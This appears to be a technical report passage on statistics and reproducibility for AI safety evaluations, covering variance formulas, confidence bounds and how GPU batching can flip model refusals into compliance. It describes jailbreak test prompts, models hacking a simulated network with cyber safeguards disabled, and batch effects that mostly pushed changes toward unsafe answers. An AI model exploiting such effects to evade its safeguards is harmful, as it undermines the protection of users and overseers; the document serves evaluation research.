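Three institutes are too few to estimate a variance well. If scores from different institutes are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 3.4 points from three scores has a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 21 points. With 30 institutes, the interval would be 2.7 to 4.6. After debugging, the standard deviation was 0.9 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 5.5. This overlaps the interval of 1.8 to 21, so the standard deviations alone don't prove that agreement improved. The better evidence is that the teams found specific causes of disagreement, and the largest discrepancy disappeared when they dealt with them.

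It is not obvious which of the two GSM8K figures better represents reproducibility. ISO 5725 assumes a standard method and a check for erroneous data, which supports using 0.9. But a published evaluation is usually the work of one team whose logs no other institute has examined, and 3.4 better reflects that situation. Both figures describe mathematics scores and can't simply be carried over to violation rates. The same kinds of mistake can still affect a safety test. For example, if a length limit cuts off a response before the harmful part, a judge may label it as safe.

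The SQuAD results are even further from an ISO 5725 study, because the institutes deliberately used different prompts. Singapore gave the model basic instructions with four examples, and the UK gave basic instructions without examples. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving detailed instructions for this test. The standard deviation of 4.7 points is more than ten times the stated errors of 0.3 to 0.4, but it mostly reflects the three chosen prompting strategies, so it does not estimate how far apart three institutes would be if they followed the same written method. It still concerns reproducibility in JCGM's broader sense, and it indicates how much a score can depend on choices that a short summary might leave out.

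Evidence from another field suggests that the size of the laboratory effect can vary with what is being measured. In *Statistical Evaluation of Measurement Precision in Linear Dose-Response Relationships via Interlaboratory Studies*, Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki (2026) analysed tests of rat lung fluid by five laboratories. The between-laboratory variance was 11 times the repeatability variance for one enzyme, but less than a third of it for total protein, which the same laboratories measured in the same study. Similarly, an institute's safety evaluation results might agree closely with those of other institutes on questions about fraud but differ on questions about weapons.

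### The later joint exercises

The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, turned to safety in its second exercise. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network tested two open models in ten languages on prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). This time Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages, and institutes from other countries checked the labels in their own languages. Having a single team run the tests makes the languages easier to compare, because differences between teams' code can't affect the comparison. But a mistake in Singapore's code could affect every language without showing up as disagreement.

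The exercise included some checks of precision. Singapore tested repeatability by running the English test three times and the Japanese test twice. It judged the results sufficiently consistent and used a single run for the rest of the analysis. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin Chinese tests independently, with the same test settings but slightly different inference environments, which came closer to testing reproducibility. Vij and colleagues conclude that "multiple test runs increase reproducibility". In ISO's terms this is only partly true, because extra runs at one institute average out the residual but do not change the laboratory effect.

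The third exercise, published in January 2026, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Singapore again ran the main test, while France and South Korea tried variations. The network also used two judge models instead of one. They disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. Because the graders could see the judges' verdicts when they made their own, their labels were not independent in ISO's sense, and the real disagreement may have been larger.

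The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, whose design was closer to an ISO 5725 study. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on two sets of hacking tasks. They began with a shared baseline: a temperature of 0.7, 10 attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then varied settings such as the temperature, the token limit and the instructions. In the pilot, the institutes had discovered some of their differences only after they had their results. The analysts also used a hierarchical statistical model to account for repeated attempts belonging to the same task.

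The institutes changed individual settings from the shared baseline to see their effects. Doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes. A higher temperature made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other, so an institute can't measure the effect of temperature on one model and use it to correct another's score. The network acknowledged that testing so few models and variations limited its conclusions. Faults in the test environment also appeared in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. These tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. Institutes that share such an environment could therefore get similar scores that are all too low.

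## Variation from sampling prompts and responses

Even if an institute always uses the same serving stack, test code and judge, the violation rate it measures still depends on which prompts it chose and which responses the model happened to produce. Draft guidance from NIST treats these as two sources of variation that add together, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). An evaluator can estimate both from a single test if it collects at least two responses to each prompt.

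### The two-level variance formula

A test has n prompts and K responses to each. Prompt i produces a violation with probability pᵢ, which the evaluator estimates by the share of the K responses that are violations. This share differs from pᵢ by chance. Because each response either is or is not a violation, the share has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K.

The probabilities themselves vary from prompt to prompt. Let σ_b² be their variance (b for "between prompts"), and let σ_w² be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the prompts (w for "within prompts"). The measured share for a randomly chosen prompt then has a variance of σ_b² + σ_w²/K. The violation rate is the average of n such shares, so its variance is

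u² = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nK)

where u is the standard uncertainty, meaning the uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent draws from a larger population and that the responses to each prompt are independent of one another.

For a given violation rate m, σ_b² and σ_w² add up to m(1 − m), the variance of a single yes-or-no label. If a model fails on the same few prompts every time, σ_b² is large and σ_w² is small, whereas σ_b² is close to zero if the failures are scattered at random over all the prompts.

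In the worked example, the judge flags 3.7% of 5,000 responses. Suppose the prompts' violation probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.12. This lies between the two extremes described earlier, in which the flags came from 19 prompts or from 185. Then σ_b² = 0.12² = 0.0144, and σ_w² = 0.037 × 0.963 − 0.0144 = 0.0212.

- The choice of prompts contributes √(0.0144 / 500), or 0.54 percentage points.
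- The random draw of responses contributes √(0.0212 / 5,000), or 0.21 percentage points.

Adding the variances and taking the square root gives a standard uncertainty of 0.57 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 2.6% to 4.8%.

If the measurand is the violation rate on these 500 prompts alone (what NIST calls benchmark accuracy), the prompt term is zero, because the set of prompts is fixed and differences between them create no uncertainty about their average. Only the 0.21 points from the responses remain, and the interval narrows to 3.3–4.1%.

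An evaluator has to estimate both variances from the labels. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, do this in two steps. To estimate σ_w², they calculate p̂(1 − p̂) for each prompt, where p̂ is the measured share, multiply it by K/(K − 1) to correct for the small number of responses, and average the results. To estimate σ_b², they subtract σ_w²/K from the variance of the measured shares. In the worked example, the measured shares would have a variance of about 0.0165, of which 0.0021 comes from the random draw of responses. An evaluator who collects only one response per prompt can't separate the two variances.

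### More responses or more prompts

Collecting more responses to the same prompts reduces only the response term. The table gives the standard uncertainty in percentage points for the 500 prompts in the worked example.

| Responses per prompt | Rate on all similar prompts | Rate on these 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
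| Unlimited | 0.54 | 0 |

Going from 10 to 100 responses per prompt takes 45,000 more responses but narrows the interval for all similar prompts by only 6%. If the evaluator had instead spread the original 5,000 responses over 5,000 different prompts, the standard uncertainty would have been 0.27 points.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much repetition can help. They gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, with five runs under each of two sets of instructions. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for new problems by at most 14% compared with a single run. The limit was this low because, on average, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The corresponding limit in the worked example is 36%, because more of its variation is within prompts. Zhou and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 0.3 and an automatic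 checker for the code, so their 14% figure may be too low for safety tests at a temperature of 1.

The best number of responses also depends on cost. If adding a prompt costs c_p and generating a response costs c_g, the most precise result for a given budget comes from

K = √(σ_w² c_p / (σ_b² c_g))

In the worked example, 10 responses per prompt would be the best choice if a new prompt cost about 68 times as much as a response, which is plausible if experts have to write and check each prompt. If the evaluator can copy prompts from a large existing collection, one response to each gives the most precise average. But a single response per prompt doesn't show which failures are consistent, so Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs. Researchers at Princeton University say this information is useful because developers can target a fixed set of failures more easily than failures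 that occur on different tasks each time.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to make responses vary less, unless the lower temperature is the one of interest. At temperature zero, each prompt's probability is close to either 0 or 1, so the variation within prompts may become variation between prompts. If the rate stayed at 3.7% and every response were repeatable, the standard uncertainty of the rate for all similar prompts would be 0.84 percentage points, however often the evaluator reran the test. Lowering the temperature might also change the rate.

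### Clustered standard errors

A common mistake is to treat all 5,000 responses as independent. The usual formula for a proportion then gives an uncertainty of √(0.037 × 0.963 / 5,000), or 0.27 percentage points. This is less than half the correct uncertainty for all similar prompts (0.57) but larger than the correct uncertainty for these 500 prompts (0.21). In Zhou and colleagues' coding tests, the same mistake made intervals about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

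Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. A cluster is a group of results that may be similar, such as the 10 responses to one prompt. The method starts with the usual variance and adds a term for each pair of results in the same cluster. The term is positive if both results are on the same side of the average and negative if they are on opposite sides. If the results within each cluster are unrelated, these terms roughly cancel out and the usual standard error is correct. If the results within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

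When prompts are the clusters, the standard error is simply the standard deviation of the 500 per-prompt violation rates divided by √500. In the worked example, this is 12.85 / 22.36, or 0.57 percentage points, the same as the two-level formula gives.

The prompts can form clusters too. Suppose the 500 prompts are really 100 harmful requests, each in five phrasings. If all five phrasings of a request have the same violation probability, the test contains only 100 independent prompts, and the standard uncertainty rises from 0.57 to 1.2 points. If the violation probabilities of the phrasings have a correlation of 0.5, the standard uncertainty is about 0.95 points. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the usual one.

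*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) disputes the common view that clustering does no harm in large samples. Clustered standard errors are calculated as if the population contains clusters that are missing from the sample. If a policy bans exactly eight categories of request and the test covers all eight, none are missing, and clustering by category could make the interval too wide. The method also assumes that the clusters are independent, and it requires a fairly large number of them.

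Comparisons between models allow a further saving. If two models answer the same prompts, they tend to fail on some of the same ones, and these shared failures cancel out in the difference. When their standard uncertainties are u_A and u_B and the prompt-level rates have a correlation of r, the standard uncertainty of the difference is

√(u_A² + u_B² − 2r·u_A·u_B)

If two models' scores each have a standard uncertainty of 0.57 points, the difference between them has a standard uncertainty of 0.81 points when the correlation r between the scores is 0, and 0.57 points when r is 0.5. A gap of 1.3 points would be statistically significant only when r is 0.5. Even with paired comparisons, Zhou and colleagues could not reliably separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking.

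### Label changes and the violation rate

Larsen's test labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The share of prompts whose responses received more than one label ranged from 18% for Gemma 3 12B to 28% for Qwen3 8B, and averaged 25% over the four models. A violation rate needs only two labels, so partial answers have to be counted as either compliance or refusals. The average falls to 18% if they count as compliance and to 11% if they count as refusals.

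The share of unstable prompts also rises with the number of responses per prompt, so two studies that sample different numbers of responses can report different shares for the same model.

Larsen also tested how well one response represents many. For Llama 3.1 8B, a randomly chosen response had the same label as the majority of the 20 responses to that prompt 92.5% of the time. When the majority was taken over five seeds at a single temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are slightly too high because the chosen response was itself counted when determining the majority.

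Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once misclassifies about 7.5% of them. A test can misclassify prompts and still estimate the overall violation rate accurately, so the 7.5% should not be read as an error in that rate. Suppose 60 of 500 prompts each have a 30% chance of producing a violation and the others never do. The average violation rate is 3.6%. A test with one response per prompt will find about 18 violations, which matches that rate. Larsen's measure counts those 18 prompts as misclassified because most of their responses would be safe if they were tested repeatedly. A test that used the majority label for each prompt would report a violation rate of zero.

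Running this test a second time would change the labels of about 25 prompts, roughly half in each direction, so the total number of violations would typically differ by about 5, or one percentage point. A single response per prompt is therefore a poor way to classify borderline prompts, but it can give a reasonable estimate of the average over many prompts.

The changes cancel out only if they are independent. A new temperature or software version might push many borderline prompts in the same direction and shift the average.

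Some of the changes also come from the judge. When Larsen's judge labelled pairs of identical responses, it gave them different labels in 3.6% of cases for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. An estimate of σ_w² therefore includes the judge's inconsistency as well as the model's. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the estimated probability for each prompt then describes the whole evaluation pipeline rather than the model alone.

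### Models of the spread between prompts

Clustered standard errors require no assumption about how the violation probabilities are distributed, but methods that make one can extract more information from the same responses.

NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version for violation rates is

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + bᵢ

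The left-hand side is the log-odds of a violation, which can take any value, so the predicted probability always stays between 0 and 1. The constant μ describes a typical prompt, and bᵢ describes how much more or less likely prompt i is to produce a violation than a typical prompt. Analysts usually assume that the bᵢ follow a normal distribution and estimate its variance from the data.

NIST applied such models to the results of 22 language models on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, one of the tests, the statistical models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. They also separated variation in a language model's answers to the same question from differences between questions. For example, some language models scored about 83% on both questions about simple tables and questions about logical validity. They answered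 individual table questions more consistently, but their performance varied more across the table questions than across the validity questions.

The narrower intervals are reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold. If a language model never fails on most prompts but nearly always fails on a few, a normal distribution of log-odds may fit badly. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions, although a few rare safety violations may contain too little information for a useful check.

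The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has developed a Bayesian method for data with several levels. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which responses belong to prompts, prompts to topics and topics to wider domains. Before seeing the data, the evaluator specifies a prior, which is a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, and the software then updates it with the results. Luettgau and colleagues intend the method partly for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results each.

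HiBayES uses partial pooling, so the estimate for each topic draws on the results for the others. Suppose other topics suggest a violation rate of about 3.7%, and this information carries the same weight as 50 responses. If 3 of 20 independent responses on a new topic are violations, the raw rate is 15%, but the pooled estimate is (0.037 × 50 + 3) / 70, or 6.9%. With 30 violations in 200 responses, the raw rate would still be 15%, but the pooled estimate would be 12.7% because the larger sample carries more weight.

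Partial pooling makes estimates from small samples more stable, but it assumes that the topics are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the others. If the model has an unusual weakness on questions about weapons, for example, partial pooling can understate that weakness until there is enough data. An evaluator concerned about a particular topic should therefore also report the raw count for that topic.

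The prior can strongly affect the estimates when violations are rare. Kher and colleagues use a simpler model that treats each prompt separately and gives its violation probability a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. If an evaluator gave every prompt in the worked example a uniform prior, which treats all probabilities as equally likely, a prompt with no flags in 10 responses would have an estimated violation probability of 1/12, or 8.3%. The estimated average over all 500 prompts would be 11.4%, three times the observed rate. Hierarchical models largely avoid this problem because they estimate the spread of the probabilities from the data.

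The simpler model can be useful for deciding which prompts to repeat. Kher and colleagues' method sends more requests where the outcome is uncertain. On two tests of agents, it reached the same accuracy with 43% to 44% fewer runs than an equal allocation needed. On 100 harmful prompts, it offered little advantage because the model behaved the same way on almost all of them.

A model of the spread also helps estimate the any-of-k rate, the chance of at least one violation in k attempts, when k is larger than the number of responses per prompt. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits a beta distribution, or a mixture of up to four, to the counts for all the prompts and calculates the rate from it. In the worked example, a beta distribution with an average of 3.7% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points gives an any-of-10 rate of 12% and an any-of-100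 rate of 22%.

That extrapolation depends on the shape of the distribution. If 8.7% of the prompts had a 43% chance of a violation and the rest had none, the average and standard deviation would be almost the same, but the any-of-100 rate would be only 9%. The data might distinguish the two distributions, because the one used for the extrapolation would produce flags on about 62 of the 500 prompts and this alternative on about 43.

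Tironi and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and science questions, using five attempts per question to predict results over 60 attempts. On 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for a calculation that used each question's observed success rate directly. With 30 questions, the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Direct counting was more accurate once the number of attempts reached k. The method assumes that attempts are independent and has not been tested in a comparable way on harmful prompts.

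### Few or no violations

The intervals so far use a normal approximation, which fails when violations are very rare. If one of 100 independent responses is a violation, the usual formula gives 1% ± 1.95%, an interval that extends below zero.

The Wilson interval corrects this. The usual formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, while Wilson's method considers each possible true rate p in turn and calculates the standard error that p would produce. It keeps every p that lies within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed rate. For N independent responses and an observed rate p̂, the limits are

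[p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For one violation in 100, this gives 0.2% to 5.4%. Larsen used Wilson intervals for the share of prompts that changed label.

An exact interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the violation rate at which the chance of seeing the observed number of violations or fewer is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing that number or more is 2.5%. For one violation in 100, the exact interval is 0.03% to 5.4%. Exact intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time but are often wider than necessary.

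Both methods assume independent responses. Replacing N with the number of independent responses that would give the same standard uncertainty makes them approximately valid for repeated responses. In the worked example, this number is 0.037 × 0.963 / 0.0057², or about 1,080 if the uncertainty is not rounded first. The 5,000 responses therefore estimate the rate on all similar prompts about as precisely as 1,080 responses to different prompts would. The Wilson interval is then 2.7% to 5.0%, slightly higher than the normal interval of 2.6% to 4.8%.

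When a test finds no violations at all, the usual standard error is zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. The binomial distribution gives a better answer. If the true rate is p, the chance of no violations in N independent responses is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. An evaluator who wants to show that a violation rate is below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 independent responses without a single violation. After 100 safe responses, the true rate could still be 3%.

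Repeated responses complicate the rule of three. Suppose an evaluator sends 300 prompts 10 times each and finds no violations in the 3,000 responses. The upper bound on the average violation rate for those 300 prompts is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. For all similar prompts, the bound could be as high as 3/300, or 1%. If the model always fails on a small share of requests and never fails on the rest, repeating a prompt adds no information, and the test has only 300 independent observations. With no violations, the evaluator can't tell from the data how failures are distributed across prompts, so a bound that makes no further assumptions should be based on the number of prompts.

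### When every run succeeds

The same reasoning gives a lower bound when every run succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of k successes in k independent runs is pᵏ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/k) for p.

| Successful runs | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Such small numbers are common in tests of agents, where a single run can take many hours. AISI built Zero Energy, for example, as a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised the network in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s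 hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

The lower bounds are 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving this run out is reasonable if the problem was equally likely to stop a successful or an unsuccessful attempt. Counting it as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's bound to 66%. Similarly, 12 failures in 12 attempts would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22%.

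These bounds hardly matter for some decisions. One success proves that a model can break into the network, and a 78% success rate would be as alarming as 100%. The bounds matter more for comparisons between models. The counts provide no evidence that either Astra model succeeds more often, but Constantin reports that runs had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

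In the two-level formula, the test of GPT-6.2 Astra has n = 1 and K = 12, because all 12 runs attacked the same network. The bound of 78% applies to Zero Energy under the conditions of the test. The results can't provide an estimate of σ_b², the variance between networks, so they give no statistical bound on how often the model would succeed against other well-defended companies. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration in the test. Such an error can help every run in the same way, and more runs on the same network would not reveal it.

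## Variation from batch-dependent kernels

The two-level variance formula treats each prompt's violation probability as fixed. On most servers, that probability depends slightly on the other requests the GPU processes at the same time. At temperature zero, this effect is occasionally enough to turn a refusal into compliance.

### From rounding to a different answer

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Thinking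 Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and obtained 102 different totals.

A language model computes its logits through a long chain of sums, many of which have thousands of terms. The GPU divides this work among its cores, which calculate in parallel. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds up the partial results. Because the same terms are added in a different order, the rounding is different.

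The inference engine can also switch to another kernel, or to other settings of the same kernel, when the batch changes. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, describe several such switches. For example, a widely used attention kernel sets the number of parts from the batch. (Attention is the operation that lets a model draw on the earlier tokens of a text.)

These differences usually shift the logits by a few hundredths or tenths. At temperature zero, the shift does not change the text if the leading token is well ahead, but it can reverse the order of the top two tokens if they are almost tied, which is called a token flip. The model then computes every later logit from a different text, and the two responses can diverge.

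Thinking Machines demonstrated this by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

### Thread timing and server load

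The timing of the GPU's cores, an older explanation for the variation, rarely needs to affect the kernels that generate text. It does affect some GPU programs, in which each core adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of the additions then depends on which core is fastest, and this can change from run to run. The kernels that generate text can instead combine the partial results in a fixed order with little loss of speed. When Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

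A server can therefore be deterministic as a whole but unpredictable to each user, because users don't control the other requests in the batch.

Rerunning a safety evaluation can fail to reveal variation caused by batching. An evaluator who sends the same 500 prompts in the same order to a private server may create the same batches each time. The two runs can then agree perfectly, even though a different batch size would have changed some of the responses.

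The timing explanation still appears in the literature, and it is correct in some cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) lists thread scheduling among the causes. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent one prompt to Qwen3-8B repeatedly, always alone and at temperature zero, and got different responses. The variation disappeared when they turned off the default attention software on their H100 GPU. At step 280 of one response, a logit's change from 24.625 to 24.5 was enough to reverse the ranking of two tokens. Before measuring the effect of batching, evaluators therefore need to check that repeated runs with the same batch give identical results.

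### Token flips and the logit gap

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty included this check in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026). They recorded which token Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, ranked highest at each of 32,640 positions in fixed texts. They processed every text alone, then alone again as an identity control, and finally in a batch of 32. Because the texts were fixed, a change in the top-ranked token at one position could not affect the next.

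The identity control produced no flips. Moving from a batch size of 1 to 32 produced flips at 62 positions (0.19%), all where the logit gap between the top token and the runner-up was below 0.05.

| Logit gap | Positions | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,405 | 62 (4.4%) |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,158 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 7,821 | 0 |
| 0.5 or more | 22,256 | 0 |

The largest change in the gap was 0.086, so a flip at a gap slightly above 0.05 was possible in principle. The 0.05 limit also applies only to this model, numerical format and GPU. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a fine-tuned version of the model in a coarser numerical format and had it write out answers to mathematics problems, flips occurred at gaps of up to 0.5, with a median of 0.125.

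Two further results suggest that changing the batch size is more like switching between a few fixed calculations than like adding noise. Batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same number of flips and the same spread of changes, probably because the software added the numbers in the same order for all three. The effect also depended on text length. With texts of 512 tokens, nothing changed at any batch size tested. With 384 tokens, nothing changed at a batch size of 32, but about 54% of the gaps changed at 8 and 16. An evaluator who tested only texts of 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that batching did not affect the model.

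A low flip rate per token can still affect many responses. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of flipping, 43% of 300-token responses would contain at least one flip. But most flips make little difference to the meaning. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 mathematics problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B at temperature zero under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. The share of correct answers stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because some answers became right and others wrong.

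### Batch effects above temperature zero

When a model samples its tokens, a near tie is no longer decisive, because both tokens already have a good chance of appearing. The batch then changes the probabilities slightly. If a token has probability p at a temperature of 1 and its logit rises by a small amount δ relative to the alternatives, its probability rises by about

p(1 − p)δ

A shift of 0.1 would raise the probability of "Sure" in the earlier example from 12% to about 13%. The same shift would add 2.5 percentage points to a probability of 50% but only 0.1 points to a probability of 1%.

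Fu and colleagues measured such shifts in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters by running the same questions with different other prompts in the batch. The variation was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1, as the formula predicts. The formula also predicts a peak at 0.5, but they found roughly the same variation throughout the middle range. The shifts affect a violation rate only at the few tokens that decide between refusal and compliance, and they may partly cancel out over 500 prompts. At temperature zero, however, the same small shift can change a prompt's violation probability from 0 to 1.

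### Changes in safety labels

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026). The paper combines four studies, all at temperature zero. Each compares the labels of responses to the same prompt under different batch conditions.

The initial study covered three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and batch sizes from 1 to 32. It used safety prompts, such as harmful instructions and jailbreaks, and capability prompts, such as questions on science and general knowledge. The capability prompts served as a control because both kinds of label should change about equally often if batching disturbed the output at random. Each row compared one prompt across conditions. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of rows and capability labels in 0.14%.

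Much of this difference came from the automated scoring. Kadadekar read 63 of the rows in which a label had changed and found that the model's behaviour had changed in only 17. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words, and the software had mislabelled one of the refusals. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, or roughly one prompt in a test of 500.

A larger study of 15 models did not confirm that batching affects safety more than capability. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The differences between models were much greater, with safety flip rates from 0.00% to 2.39%. The type of alignment training did not explain these differences (p = 0.942), although 15 models are too few to rule out a connection. How often the text changed at all was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.909 with the safety flip rate. Evaluators can measure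 this without a judge, so it is an easy way to screen models. The study scored responses by text patterns without manual correction, so its flip rates may be too high.

Kadadekar also tested whether the content of the other requests matters when the batch size stays at 8. The study found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only changes of at least 4.7 percentage points. In the worked example, an effect just below that limit could more than double the violation rate of 3.7%. Kadadekar could confirm from logs in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch, which would also tend to hide an effect.

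The direction of the changes was not consistent. In the 15-model study, 159 responses changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed from refusal to compliance. In the study of batch content, 28 of the 31 changes were towards the unsafe answer. An evaluator therefore can't assume that any error from testing one request at a time will overstate the risk.

In the last study, Kadadekar tested the cause by selecting 55 rows whose scores had changed earlier and rerunning them on one H100 GPU, first with the standard version of the vLLM engine and then with its batch-invariant kernels. With the standard version, 22 labels and 25 texts changed, while none changed with the batch-invariant kernels. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the 22 label changes. Because all 55 rows were chosen for being unstable, the result doesn't show how often labels change in general.

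The figure of 0.16% needs similar care because it depends on one reviewer's judgement and comes from three small models far less capable than current commercial systems. Kadadekar makes no claim about very large models, models spread over many GPUs or temperatures above zero. The range from 0.00% to 2.39% is probably more useful, because it shows that an evaluator can't safely apply one model's rate to another. At 2.39%, the labels of 12 out of 500 prompts would change.

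### How batch-invariant kernels work

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a request in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. The order can still depend on the request itself, for example on its length. Thinking Machines identified three operations that need new kernels because each involves long sums.

Normalization rescales the list of numbers that represents a token so that they stay within a convenient range. The kernel does this by adding up the squares of all the numbers in the list. The standard method gives each list to one core and splits lists only when there are too few to occupy all the cores. The invariant kernel never splits them, so some cores are idle when the batch is small, but a small batch doesn't take long to process.

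Matrix multiplication combines these lists with the model's weights. The kernel divides the table of results into rectangular tiles, and one core normally computes all the sums in a tile. For a small batch, standard software may split the sums or use smaller tiles, and the GPU's instructions for smaller tiles can add numbers in a different order. The invariant kernel uses the same tile size and instructions for every batch. In Thinking Machines' tests, it ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

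Attention is the hardest case. To produce one new token, the kernel has to sum over all the earlier tokens, and there may be thousands. Computing each sum in one piece would be slow, so the kernel has to split it even in deterministic mode. Standard software splits the tokens evenly into as many parts as it needs to occupy the GPU. It might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 in one batch and two parts of 500 in another. The invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts instead of their number. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always form three parts of 256 and one of 232.

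The kernel also has to treat cached and new tokens alike. Engines cache the intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If a kernel works in blocks of 32 and handles the cached tokens separately, a text with 80 cached and 48 new tokens takes three blocks plus two, while the same 128 tokens without a cache take four. The invariant version puts all the tokens into one layout before it starts adding.

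### Speed and coverage

Both vLLM and SGLang, another common engine, now offer a deterministic mode based on this approach, but it makes them slower. In September 2025 LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang on a single GPU. In November 2026 Xin and colleagues measured delays 39% to 49% longer than normal for SGLang on one GPU. With large models on four GPUs, the time per token was 1.6 to 6.3 times normal in SGLang and 2.8 to 10.3 times normal in vLLM. The highest figures come from servers where requests were piling up.

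Part of the problem is that both engines use a single conservative kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues' own system, Detent, keeps the faster kernels and fixes only the settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. Its time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. *MarginGate* (2026) instead recomputes only the risky steps, where the logit gap is small, using a slower deterministic calculation.

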